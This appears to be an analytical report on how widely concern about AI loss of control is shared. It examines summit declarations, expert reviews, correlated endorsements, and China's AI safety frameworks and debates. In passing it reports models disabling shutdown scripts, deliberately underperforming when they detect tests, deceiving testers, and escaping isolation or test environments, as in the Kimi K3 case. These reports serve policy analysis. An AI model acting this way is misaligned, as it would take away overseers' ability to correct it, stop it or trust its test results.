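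India designed the fourth summit around development. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) has seven themes, including skills, science, energy efficiency and affordable access to computing. Its security section recommends industry-led measures, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times in the full text. That may be why the United States could sign. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House adviser Michael Kratsios rejected centralised oversight of AI at the summit and urged countries to build on American technology.

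Companies made two promises in New Delhi: to publish data on how people use their systems and to test those systems in more languages. Neither concerns loss of control. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that delegates had discussed that risk in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but the official outcome did not include it. Brakel's job is to campaign on the subject, so his account would be more convincing if a delegate with no stake in it said the same.

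At least one more recent text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has safety in its title again. The Dutch government published the declaration on 10 November 2026. Its endorsers call the opportunities and risks of frontier models "inherently global" and say that no state or company can manage all of them alone. Switzerland will host the next summit in the series in Geneva in June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026).

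AI systems became far more capable between the Seoul and New Delhi summits, and researchers learned more about how these systems deceive their testers. Yet the later declarations contained less about loss of control. The host and the American administration had changed. The declarations are thus a poor measure of how worried governments are, and the later omissions are equally weak evidence that governments had stopped worrying.

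### Two expert syntheses

Scientific reviews have less need to satisfy every participant. The governments at Bletchley commissioned one, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote its second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to its advisory panel, including Brazil, China, India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and the United Nations. The United States is not among the nominators named. The panel gives only technical advice, and the writers alone decide the content. According to a disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

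So it would be wrong to say that 30 governments believe what the report contains, and more useful to look at who wrote it. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the project, is among the best-known scientists warning about AI. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute and at Mila, the Quebec institute Bengio founded, run the secretariat. Some of the writers come from organisations close to effective altruism, such as Forethought, where MacAskill works. Other contributors do not share that outlook. Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, are known for arguing that AI is a normal technology whose effects will arrive slowly.

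The report treats loss of control as one risk among many, listing it under malfunctions alongside ordinary unreliability, and notes that experts disagree about whether it could happen. It also warns that models have become more likely to detect when they are being tested, so tests could miss dangerous abilities. The choice of risks partly reflects this edition's narrower scope. It covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier and drops bias, privacy and copyright, which the first edition included.

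*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, goes further. It describes AI behaviour that undermines human control as both a major practical problem for safety testing now and an early warning of loss of control. It adds that developers increasingly use AI to supervise AI, so people may struggle to understand the oversight system itself. It calls for research on tests that still work when a model hides its abilities, and on ways to check the AI supervisors.

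Singapore's government convened this group, but no governments nominated its members, and the contributors spoke for themselves. They included staff from Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, and officials from the safety institutes of Japan, South Korea and Britain. But a meeting about priorities for AI safety research attracts people who think such research matters, and the secretariat included people from the Future of Life Institute and from Concordia AI in Beijing. The document is good evidence that Chinese and Western specialists can agree on what to study, but not that they agree on how likely loss of control is, because it doesn't estimate that likelihood.

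### How many independent voices?

Galton's problem applies to signatures too. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for it, which they use when they interview several people from the same village:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of endorsers and r is the average correlation between them. The formula comes from how averaging reduces error. If 28 people estimate something independently, with errors of similar size, averaging their estimates divides the variance of the error by 28. If their errors tend to go in the same direction, averaging reduces the variance less, and the effective number is the number of independent people whose average would be equally accurate.

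When r is 0, the 28 countries at Bletchley count as 28. When r is 0.1, the denominator is 1 + 27 × 0.1 = 3.7, and they count as about 7.6. When r is 0.5, they count as about 1.9.

Adding more names helps little, because the effective number of independent voices can never exceed 1/r. With a correlation of 0.1, the 90 countries in New Delhi would count as about 9.1 independent voices, and the 28 at Bletchley as about 7.6. Even if the average correlation among the signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence were only 0.01, their 71,390 signatures would count as about 100.

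The difference matters for what one should believe. Suppose that each government would be 1.2 times as likely to endorse a warning if the danger were real as if it were not. Twenty-eight independent endorsements would raise a starting probability of 10 per cent to about 95 per cent. With 7.6 effective endorsements it would rise to about 31 per cent, and with 1.9 to about 14 per cent. (Treating the effective number as a count of independent likelihood ratios is a rough shortcut, but it gives a fair idea of the scale.)

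A list of signatures isn't enough to calculate r, because a correlation measures whether two people's judgments vary together, and everyone on the list signed the same document. The list would look the same whether 28 governments had each studied AI for a year or 27 had copied the first. To calculate r, a researcher would need to see the same governments make many separate judgments that they could have made differently, and to know which judgments turned out to be wrong.

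Shared sources raise r even when the sources are good. If ten ministries rely on the *International AI Safety Report* and it misses something, all ten will make the same mistake.

### Evidence about the correlation

The way diplomats produce these texts suggests that the signatures are highly correlated. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, officials in Brussels sent delegations the text "to be adopted" there. A draft of the New Delhi text, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), had a blank for the number of countries. Governments can object to a draft, and some do, but most choose between signing a text others wrote and being conspicuously absent.

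The declarations governments signed later are even better evidence. Of the 28 countries that warned of catastrophic harm at Bletchley, 22 signed the Paris statement and 26 signed the New Delhi declaration, neither of which mentions loss of control. Their signatures followed each host's agenda. No one has measured r, but 0.5 is easier to defend than 0.1 for judging whether governments independently recognised a danger in 2023.

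The refusals in Paris are evidence on the other side, since they show that a government with strong objections will decline to sign. Rivalry might also make governments' signatures less correlated. China and the United States have little reason to adopt each other's mistakes about a strategic technology, so their agreement at Bletchley is stronger evidence than agreement between France and Germany, which coordinate their positions through the EU. It would be stronger still if the text had required either of them to give something up. China's reasons for signing need separate treatment, because they bear on whether its government shares the worry at all.

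Some of the same people were involved in several of these documents. At least 14 of the first 50 signatories of the 2023 sentence also signed the Call for AI Red Lines, and so did eight of the 14 members of the Singapore steering committee. Bengio signed all three open statements, chaired the international report and sat on the Singapore committee. He also joined Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao at a 2024 meeting in Beijing that produced the *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Citing these six documents as separate signs of scientific concern therefore counts Bengio six times.

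The organisers build on one another's work too. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes the Statement on Superintelligence as a continuation of earlier letters, including the centre's own. The Call for AI Red Lines convened six workshops in five countries and reports that participants "independently" raised the same six kinds of risk, including loss of control. But people who accept an invitation to discuss red lines for AI will have a fair idea of what the organisers consider dangerous.

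An evangelical pastor, an admiral and a computer scientist read different things and trust different people, so a mistake that is common in Berkeley is less likely to mislead all three. But they may have signed because of different concerns. If the pastor objects to superintelligence because it usurps a human role and the admiral because it could start a war, their signatures, though independent, don't corroborate the claim that machines will escape control.

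A better procedure would collect judgments before anyone circulates a draft. Each government could ask its own specialists to write down how likely loss of control is and why, without seeing what the others wrote. The governments could then publish all the answers together, including those from governments that see no danger. Repeating this every year would show whose estimates change together and whether they change when the evidence does. It would also produce a list of the governments that disagree, which no summit has yet offered.

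## China as a test case

China is the best single country for testing whether concern about AI existential risk is parochial. Its companies build AI systems close to the best American ones, so its specialists know the technology first-hand. Its politics and press are very different from California's. Its government also has a strong reason to dismiss American warnings about AI, because some of the people who issue them want to keep advanced chips out of China. If Chinese officials still take the risk of losing control of AI seriously, it is hard to attribute their concern to loyalty to a Bay Area subculture or to American power.

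Much of what English-speaking readers know about Chinese concern comes from *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter that collects Chinese statements about AI risk, especially extreme risk. Its publisher, Concordia AI, is a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and brings Chinese and foreign experts together. The newsletter is a useful source on individual documents but a poor guide to how common the concern is, because Concordia AI looks for people who express it.

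### The official texts, 2023 to 2026

Chinese officials talked about keeping AI under human control before they described how people might lose that control. The diplomat Zhang Jun and the scientist Zeng Yi raised the subject at a UN Security Council meeting in July 2023, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1*. Around the same time, Robin Li, head of the technology company Baidu, warned that people could lose control of advanced AI. China signed the Bletchley Declaration that November.

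The first explicit official scenario dates from September 2024, when TC260, the committee that drafts many of China's AI standards, published an AI Safety Governance Framework under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. According to the Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the committee could not rule out that future AI would obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The framework proposed little to prevent this, since most of its technical measures were aimed at other risks, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* points out.

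The second version, from September 2025, added a sudden, unexpected leap in intelligence to the scenario and made "preventing loss of control" part of a governing principle. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the countermeasures: humans should keep the final decision at critical stages, and developers should consider circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

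Chinese specialists interpreted this version in stronger terms. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that it had brought existential risks into policy, including AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour. China Daily reports that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote on the regulator's website that the framework protects, among other things, the long-term survival of humanity.

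In 2026 China's top leaders spoke about losing control of AI. The OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026) reports that Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Dalian in June that humanity could lose control of AI if governments delayed regulation. The report is a machine-written summary, so his exact wording is uncertain. In July, Xi Jinping referred to "loss of control" (失控, *shikong*) in his keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai and said that AI should always remain under human control. Rebecca Arcesati, who studies Chinese technology policy at a Berlin institute, notes in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was his first known use of the phrase about AI in particular. In January he had used it about future technologies in general.

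The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out on 14 September and describes more concretely how control could fail. The 2024 scenario included self-awareness, which the standard argument for AI existential risk does not need. In 2026 the committee wrote that a model may break rules, take permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive its testers or refuse instructions to complete its task, which is the reasoning behind instrumental convergence.

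The committee supports this account with cases from industry reports. Some models, when ordered to shut down, altered or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse. In a third case, models escaped isolation and broke into outside systems to improve their test scores, which closely resembles what OpenAI's agents did to the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The preface adds that AI has begun to accelerate its own improvement, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of that improvement will exceed what they can predict and control.

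The frameworks are non-binding guidance, but Sheehan and Singer expect Chinese regulators to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than American regulators would. TC260 published a draft plan for standards four months after the first version. More specific guidelines followed in May 2026 for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. These require developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. But they list "operational loss of control" beside data poisoning and software flaws, so the phrase probably refers to an agent that goes wrong in ordinary use rather than one that takes power.

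### What "control" means

Arcesati points out that "controllable" (可控, *kekong*), a stock term in Chinese AI policy, can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* (2025) treats an official's use of the slogan "safe, reliable, and controllable" as a sign of concern about losing control of AI, but Chinese officials apply that slogan to technology in general.

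The word Xi used is less ambiguous. Even so, Arcesati doubts that China's leaders worry about alignment as foreign safety researchers understand it. The day before Xi's speech, the Communist Party's main theory journal published an essay that gave human control a wider meaning, which included preserving human judgment and power in an age of AI. Someone could share that worry without imagining a machine that resists shutdown. Sheehan and Singer also mention a political meaning, which is that AI beyond human control would be beyond the party's control too.

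These doubts apply more to the speeches than to TC260's 2026 framework, which describes some of the same failures that Western safety researchers do, such as models disabling shutdown scripts or hiding their abilities from testers. A regulator that cared only about censorship would have little reason to write about them.

They differ more about whether people can prevent them. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese policymakers mostly see AI as powerful but governable. "One-click control" is an example of this view, but it helps only if the system lets the click take effect. Good saw this problem in 1970, and TC260's own cases of disabled shutdown scripts illustrate it.

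The term "existential risk" has hardly entered Chinese debate. Gittings (2025), in *Existential Risk*, found the usual Chinese equivalent (生存风险, *shengcun fengxian*) mostly in translations and summaries of foreign work. Translations can also mislead. In his example, the official English version of a 2023 government paper calls the survival of civilisation an "existential issue", but the Chinese adjective means something closer to "actual". However, his research is mainly about pandemics, climate change and nuclear weapons. Officials can also have the idea without using the term. TC260, for example, promises timely measures against risks to "human survival and development".

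### How much priority the risk gets

This report defines AI x-risk concern to include the belief that the danger deserves priority now. Chinese official documents mostly don't go that far. TC260's 2026 framework, which describes models deceiving their testers, calls promoting AI innovation the first priority.

In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry that also tests AI systems, published a report that ranks risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT gave "medium-low priority" to loss of control over self-aware, human-level AI, which it judged extremely severe but unlikely soon. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries ranked higher. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation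 for loss of control. An effective altruist who multiplied severity by probability might have ranked loss of control first based on the same judgments.

CAICT has since paid the risk more attention. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that CAICT added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark in February 2026. However, the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list.

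Some Chinese legal scholars want to go much further. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposes giving the central government the legal power to suspend development of AI systems that pose extreme risks. He cites warnings from leading AI scientists that misaligned superintelligence could threaten human survival. But he acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law at all.

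Elite students were not very worried either, at least in 2024. From 18 to 20 April that year, Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University through online forums open only to current students. When students were asked "In your opinion, what are the most likely causes of human extinction?", misaligned AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Corvino and Li also asked how much the students worried that AI machines "could eventually pose a threat to the human race". Only 17 per cent agreed that AI could pose such a threat, and 64 per cent disagreed.

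American adults also ranked AI last when Rethink Priorities, a research group close to effective altruism, asked them a nearly identical question in 2023, so the ranking does not show that Chinese students think differently from Americans. The two groups differed more on the second question. In a similar YouGov poll of 1,000 American adults, 44 per cent thought extinction from AI at least somewhat likely, but the answers are not directly comparable because the Americans rated a likelihood while the students agreed or disagreed with a statement.

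The students' answers also depended on what they were asked to compare. When Corvino and Li asked which AI risks concerned them most, existential risk came second in first-place votes, behind surveillance and loss of privacy. Many students apparently thought that AI was unlikely to end humanity but that this would be among the worst things it could do.

The sample consisted of volunteers at two universities. They gave their WeChat IDs to receive a small payment, so they may have been careful about what they said. Such caution matters less for the questions about extinction than for those about government regulation, which 85 per cent supported. The survey is also more than two years old and took place five months before TC260 published its first scenario. The results suggest that officials did not get the idea from widespread alarm among the country's best students.

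### Chinese reactions to the slowdown call

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading companies to slow AI development and asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Two days later a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", in Xinhua's English wording (*Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance*, 2026).

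Guo was probably dismissing the idea of a threat from China, not from AI. He was answering a Reuters question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American security. The Chinese wording, in Sina's *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026), is closer to "spreading all kinds of threat narratives", but an English-speaking reader could easily take his remark as a denial that AI is dangerous.

His answer to a Bloomberg reporter the next day supports this reading. He said that the faster AI develops, the sooner people must improve measures to prevent loss of control, and he cited TC260's new framework. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) had reported the framework's release on the same evening as his first remarks.

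TC260 did not write the framework in reply to Amodei. It runs to about 130 pages in Chinese and English, far too long to write in two days. Both earlier versions also came out in September, during China's annual cybersecurity week. Concordia AI's newsletter ran the headline that the regulator had flagged loss-of-control risks on 10 September, two days before Amodei's essay.

State media attacked the slowdown call more fiercely than the ministry did. An editorial in the Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding China back (The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, 2026). The editorial also argued that excluding China from AI innovation would increase the "risks of loss of control", which assumes such risks exist. Chinese experts argued that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate aim to contain China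 (Qi, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, 2026).

A longer article, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), accepts that there are "legitimate safety concerns" but attributes the call to commercial motives. Its reasons are that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and that strict safety rules would cost newcomers more than established firms. It also quotes David Sacks, a former AI official in the Trump White House, who had called the proposal regulatory capture. American and Chinese critics of the slowdown thus agreed about its motives, despite their differences on most other issues.

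The Chinese critics have a point about the policy itself. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes Amodei's prediction that his measures would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly". Even a Chinese official who is terrified of losing control of AI would have reason to oppose those measures. Three months later, Chinese AI experts still rejected a slowdown but supported safety measures and international cooperation, according to Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (2026).

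Some Chinese technologists dismiss the danger. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, found people on Chinese technology forums who regarded Amodei's talk of major AI risks as tired alarmism. They were discussing a popular post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Liu expects AI to write a specialised kind of code as well as he does within a year. He compared Anthropic permanently controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He is worried about how a few companies would use powerful AI rather than about AI acting by itself. A handful of posts can't show how common either view is among Chinese engineers, but they do show that official texts don't represent everyone's views.

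### How the idea reached China

Chinese specialists developed these ideas in contact with Western work. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in Chinese in 2015, and in 2022 a Chinese business newspaper published a long review of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book about existential risk. In July 2024, two months before TC260's first framework, the state news agency Xinhua ran an article about the danger that AI agents could deceive people and escape their control. The article drew on the work of Harvard professor Jonathan Zittrain and on a paper in *Science* by Bengio, Hinton, Yao and others.

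The International Dialogues on AI Safety have regularly brought together scientists from China and the West since 2023. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua convene them with Bengio, Hinton and Berkeley's Stuart Russell. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes the fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025. The participants warned that advanced AI systems might deceive humans and escape control, and that some existing systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' safety efforts. The signatories included Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan, who advises China's central government. Hinton also met Shanghai's party secretary, who sits on the Politburo, and a vice-minister of science.

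The third meeting, in Venice, ended on 8 September 2024, the day before TC260 published its first framework. The Venice statement came too late to shape the framework, but the two earlier meetings could have influenced it.

Several of the Chinese scientists involved studied or worked abroad. Yao earned two doctorates in the United States and taught at Princeton. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and has chaired TC260's working group on AI safety since March 2026, spent years at IBM in New York. Their time abroad is weak evidence that they learned to fear AI there. Yao moved to Tsinghua in 2004, five years before LessWrong was founded. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, earned his doctorate in Japan. Three months after the briefing, he warned that AI that directs its own training could exceed human forecasts and control.

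Concordia AI is the most direct link to the international AI safety community. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement, and it co-organised a meetup to coincide with an effective altruism conference in Singapore. Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote a framework for managing severe risks, including strategic deception and self-replication, and tested 18 leading models against it. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) reports that the laboratory used testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute, and that safety commitments by 17 Chinese companies closely resemble those AI developers made at the Seoul summit.

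### Convergence, diffusion or diplomacy

There is little evidence that Chinese experts reached the idea of AI existential risk independently. TC260's 2024 scenario of an AI that gathers resources, copies itself and seeks power closely resembles the abilities OpenAI described testing for in its 2023 report on GPT-4, and a common source is much more likely than a coincidence. The best evidence of separate thinking is the attention Chinese texts give to self-awareness. CAICT also lists it as a frontier risk, and cites a case of AI agents conversing in a non-human language. The case is a poor argument for self-awareness, since programs can exchange signals without being aware of anything, but the drafters evidently added ideas of their own.

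Diffusion explains the vocabulary, the testing methods and the order of events, but not why the government accepted the idea. Chinese officials reject plenty of foreign ideas, and no donor in California could make the internet regulator adopt this one. Sheehan and Singer list leading Chinese research laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, among the contributors to the 2025 framework. These contributors could examine the claim for themselves and had no obvious reason to flatter American AI companies. Because they already knew the foreign arguments, their agreement is weaker evidence than an independent conclusion would be, but stronger than mere repetition.

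Diplomatic positioning explains much of what Chinese leaders say to foreigners. Xi spoke about loss of control at an international conference where China was promoting its new World AI Cooperation Organization. The China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, first appeared at the Paris summit in 2025. Later that year, AI Frontiers found that it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese, which suggests that its purpose is not domestic.

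The frameworks fit this explanation less well. TC260 published English translations, but Sheehan and Singer argue that the 2025 version was mainly for Chinese readers. TC260 released it at a domestic cybersecurity event, not at the UN General Assembly a week later, and the previous version had already led to Chinese standards. Singer convenes unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, so he may hope to find common ground, but the dates and the standards are easy to check. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests that the motive is more bureaucratic and that the annual updates keep the regulator influential while it avoids new binding laws.

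China has so far sacrificed little to reduce AI risk, which makes it harder to tell whether its stated concern is sincere or diplomatic. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though compliance was patchy elsewhere too. A binding limit that delayed a Chinese company's best model because of loss-of-control risk would be much stronger evidence of sincere concern than another framework.

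Most plausibly, the idea came mainly from abroad, Chinese specialists found it credible enough to put into official guidance, and leaders then found it useful in foreign policy. This is strong evidence against the claim that only one subculture takes loss of control seriously. It is weaker evidence that AI is dangerous, because the Chinese specialists were not independent of the Western ones. It also gives little support to the view that the danger deserves priority now, a view CAICT rejected.

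### Whether concern rose as Chinese models improved

Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, suggests in the DigiChina forum that concern grew as Chinese AI approached the frontier. While Chinese models lagged, she writes, decision-makers treated the safety of general-purpose models as a distant problem. This could mean that they began to worry once China had dangerous models of its own, as one would expect if their concern tracks the risk. But Lu also gives a commercial reason. A country that wants to sell AI abroad benefits from showing that it shares its customers' worries.

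The dates only partly support Lu's suggestion. TC260 published its first loss-of-control scenario four months before DeepSeek released R1, the model that convinced many observers that Chinese labs had nearly caught up. CAICT gave the risk medium-to-low priority ten months after R1, when alarm should have increased if she is right.

The rank of the people expressing concern does fit her account better. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, speaking at Davos in January 2025, compared safety to a car's brakes. He spoke within days of R1's release, and his main subject was reckless competition. Li and Xi did not speak explicitly about loss of control until 2026. Xi's speech coincided with the Chinese company Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3, a model that alarmed policymakers in Washington.

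Too much else changed in those two years to credit Chinese progress alone. AI systems everywhere became more capable, and reports of models deceiving their testers accumulated. In early 2026 OpenClaw, an AI agent, spread rapidly in China, and several government agencies issued warnings about it. The warnings were about leaked data, malicious plugins and hidden instructions, not a takeover, but the episode made the behaviour of agents a national issue. The United States also shows that greater capability doesn't always lead to official concern. It has the most advanced models in the world, but its president calls the idea of an AI takeover a hoax.

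Future texts could help to distinguish between the explanations. Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British testing environment in August 2026, so Chinese regulators now have a case from their own industry. If they are worried about misbehaviour by domestic models, they will probably start to cite such cases and restrict the companies responsible. If they mainly want to reassure foreign customers, their warnings will probably stay in speeches and English translations, and Chinese developers will notice little difference.

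## Whether the argument depends on local values

Chinese officials who accept that people could lose control of AI, but put innovation first, agree with only part of the argument for AI x-risk concern. Writing the argument out as separate premises makes it easier to see which parts depend on the values of a Californian subculture:

1. AI may come to exceed human abilities.
2. Its goals may differ from ours.
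3. It could then escape correction.
4. The result could be human extinction.
5. This deserves priority now.

The first four premises are claims about what could happen. Values can make people more willing to believe such claims, but checking them doesn't require any particular values. The fifth premise is about what people should do, so it depends on values, and the question is whether those values are unusual. Some critics argue that local values also shape the factual premises, through the ideas of intelligence and agency behind them.

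### The concept of intelligence

People outside Silicon Valley have little reason to reject the premise that AI may exceed human abilities, since it already does in chess and many other tasks. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist argued in *Nature* that existing systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards.

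Gebru and Torres object to the idea of general intelligence itself. They trace the effort to build AGI to eugenics, and in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* Gebru said she was surprised to find the link so direct. She pointed to Ben Goertzel, who co-wrote the first book on AGI and who, she said, wanted to create nonhuman successors to humanity.

The idea that mental ability gives some people a right to rule others is much older, as Cave (2020) shows in *The Problem with Intelligence*. Aristotle thought that people who lacked reason were slaves by nature, and European colonisers used supposed differences in intellect to justify taking land. Francis Galton, who raised the problem of counting independent cases, also invented the word "eugenics". In the early twentieth century, American psychologists who supported eugenics turned a French test for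 finding children who needed special teaching into a way of ranking people. During the First World War they tested 1.75 million army recruits.

Cave suggests that this history contributes to the fear of superintelligence. People who believe that the clever naturally dominate will expect a cleverer machine to dominate them, and those used to being at the top have the most to lose.

Some people who warn about AI do use the concept that Cave criticises. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which released the 2023 statement on extinction. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches the mental versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score systems on ten abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard model in intelligence testing. Raymond Cattell, one of the psychologists the theory is named after, promoted eugenics.

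But the premise doesn't need this concept. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes the case for concern without relying on "superintelligence". Its test is whether a technology could transform the world at least as much as humanity has, in a way that humanity could not stop. One can judge this by looking at separate abilities, such as finding security holes, persuading officials or running experiments, without combining them into a single score or ranking people. Cave also accepts that the political uses of intelligence testing do not discredit the whole science.

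*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) agrees that ideas of AGI are full of value judgments, but warns that sceptics, including Torres and DAIR's founder, Gebru, may treat those ideas as more alike than they are. Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because nobody has specified what it is for. This argument supports the concern about AI risk. They recommend building systems for well-defined tasks, which would also remove much of the danger of losing control.

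Cave's criticism does apply to anyone who infers takeover from greater intelligence alone, as Turing did in 1951. Physicists are cleverer than most politicians, but they don't rule the world. A capable AI system is dangerous only if its goals conflict with ours and people cannot correct it.

### The machine as a portrait of capitalism

The American science-fiction writer Ted Chiang offers a cultural explanation of why people expect a machine to have such goals. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) discusses Elon Musk's example of an AI that is given the task of picking strawberries and keeps redesigning itself to pick more, until it destroys civilisation to make room for strawberry fields. Chiang thought this AI sounded like a technology company. In his view, billionaires imagine an AI that will stop at nothing because they behaved that way themselves, and have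 unconsciously created "a devil in their own image".

*Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Alexander, 2018) replied that one can find a resemblance between almost any theory and the people who believe it. Alexander joked that nuclear physicists believed in chain reactions because they had started one, from a discovery about atoms to a letter to President Roosevelt to the destruction of two cities. He also observed that many Hollywood celebrities campaign against global warming and that some people in Hollywood have behaved terribly, neither of which has any bearing on whether carbon dioxide warms the planet. The reply is a good one even though Alexander was defending his own rationalist community.

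He could have made a stronger historical case. He credited the theory to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but Wiener's bottle factory and Lem's regulator came decades earlier, and Lem was writing in communist Poland. Planned economies also had trouble with badly chosen targets. In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev complained that Soviet factories made chandeliers as heavy as possible because planners measured output in tons.

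Chiang's comparison can even make the danger more believable. If companies sacrifice everything else to profit, they shouldn't be the ones to choose the goals of a very powerful system or decide when to switch it off. *My cover story in Jacobin*, a post about an article in an American socialist magazine, makes a similar argument. An AI able to threaten humanity would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, so "unplugging" it might be harder than unplugging the New York Stock Exchange. The post's suspicion of corporations is not a typical Silicon Valley value, although the post appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum and so isn't independent of the movement.

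Chiang also complained that the idea of superintelligence is so vague that a superintelligence could take almost any form, including a mathematician that does nothing but prove theorems. But the premise is only that a machine's goals may differ from ours. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) cites Bostrom's thesis that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal. The thesis doesn't show that dangerous goals are likely, but even Chiang's mathematician could be dangerous, because a machine that cared only about theorems might try to acquire all the world's computers.

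His later criticism is more serious. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he argued that an intelligence explosion looks less plausible the more closely one examines its assumptions. People outside Silicon Valley can assess that argument regardless of their views on billionaires.

### Whether the argument assumes a Western idea of agency

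In the usual story, the AI that escapes correction is a lone agent with a fixed goal of getting as much of something as it can. *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022) criticises the individualism of such pictures and contrasts them with ubuntu, an ethical tradition of sub-Saharan Africa whose best-known saying is that a person is a person through other persons. In Sabelo Mhlambi's account, which *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarises, people achieve personhood through how they treat their community, and they can lose that personhood.

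Ubuntu is a view of what people are, and perhaps of what AI ought to be, but it does not predict how a company's system will behave. A machine that pursued its task regardless of everyone around it would clearly violate ubuntu, so someone raised in that tradition has as much reason to worry about it as a utilitarian does.

The argument also doesn't require a perfect maximiser. It requires only a system that keeps working when people try to stop it, as the models in TC260's cases did when they disabled their shutdown scripts. People could also lose control with no single agent responsible, if hospitals, banks and power grids depended on AI so heavily that nobody dared turn it off. Someone used to thinking about relationships might notice that danger sooner than someone looking for a rogue machine.

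Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher in Pretoria, argues from African ethics that AI should not maximise utility. He regards AI systems as tools and their designers as the moral agents. If a self-driving car fails to stop for pedestrians, whoever built it or let it onto the street is to blame, but holding them responsible doesn't remove the danger to pedestrians.

### Extinction, and who counts as "us"

The premise that AI could cause extinction has the least direct evidence. Someone may reject it because they doubt that software could kill people in every remote village, or because they expect people to notice the danger in time. Both objections are about machines and institutions, and people of any culture can raise them.

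*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that talk of superintelligence has religious undertones, with all-knowing beings, last days and a promise of immortality. Opponents conclude that ethics should deal with the "small" problems of existing systems. The resemblance is a reason to check whether believers are repeating an old story, but, like Chiang's comparison, it cannot show that the story is false.

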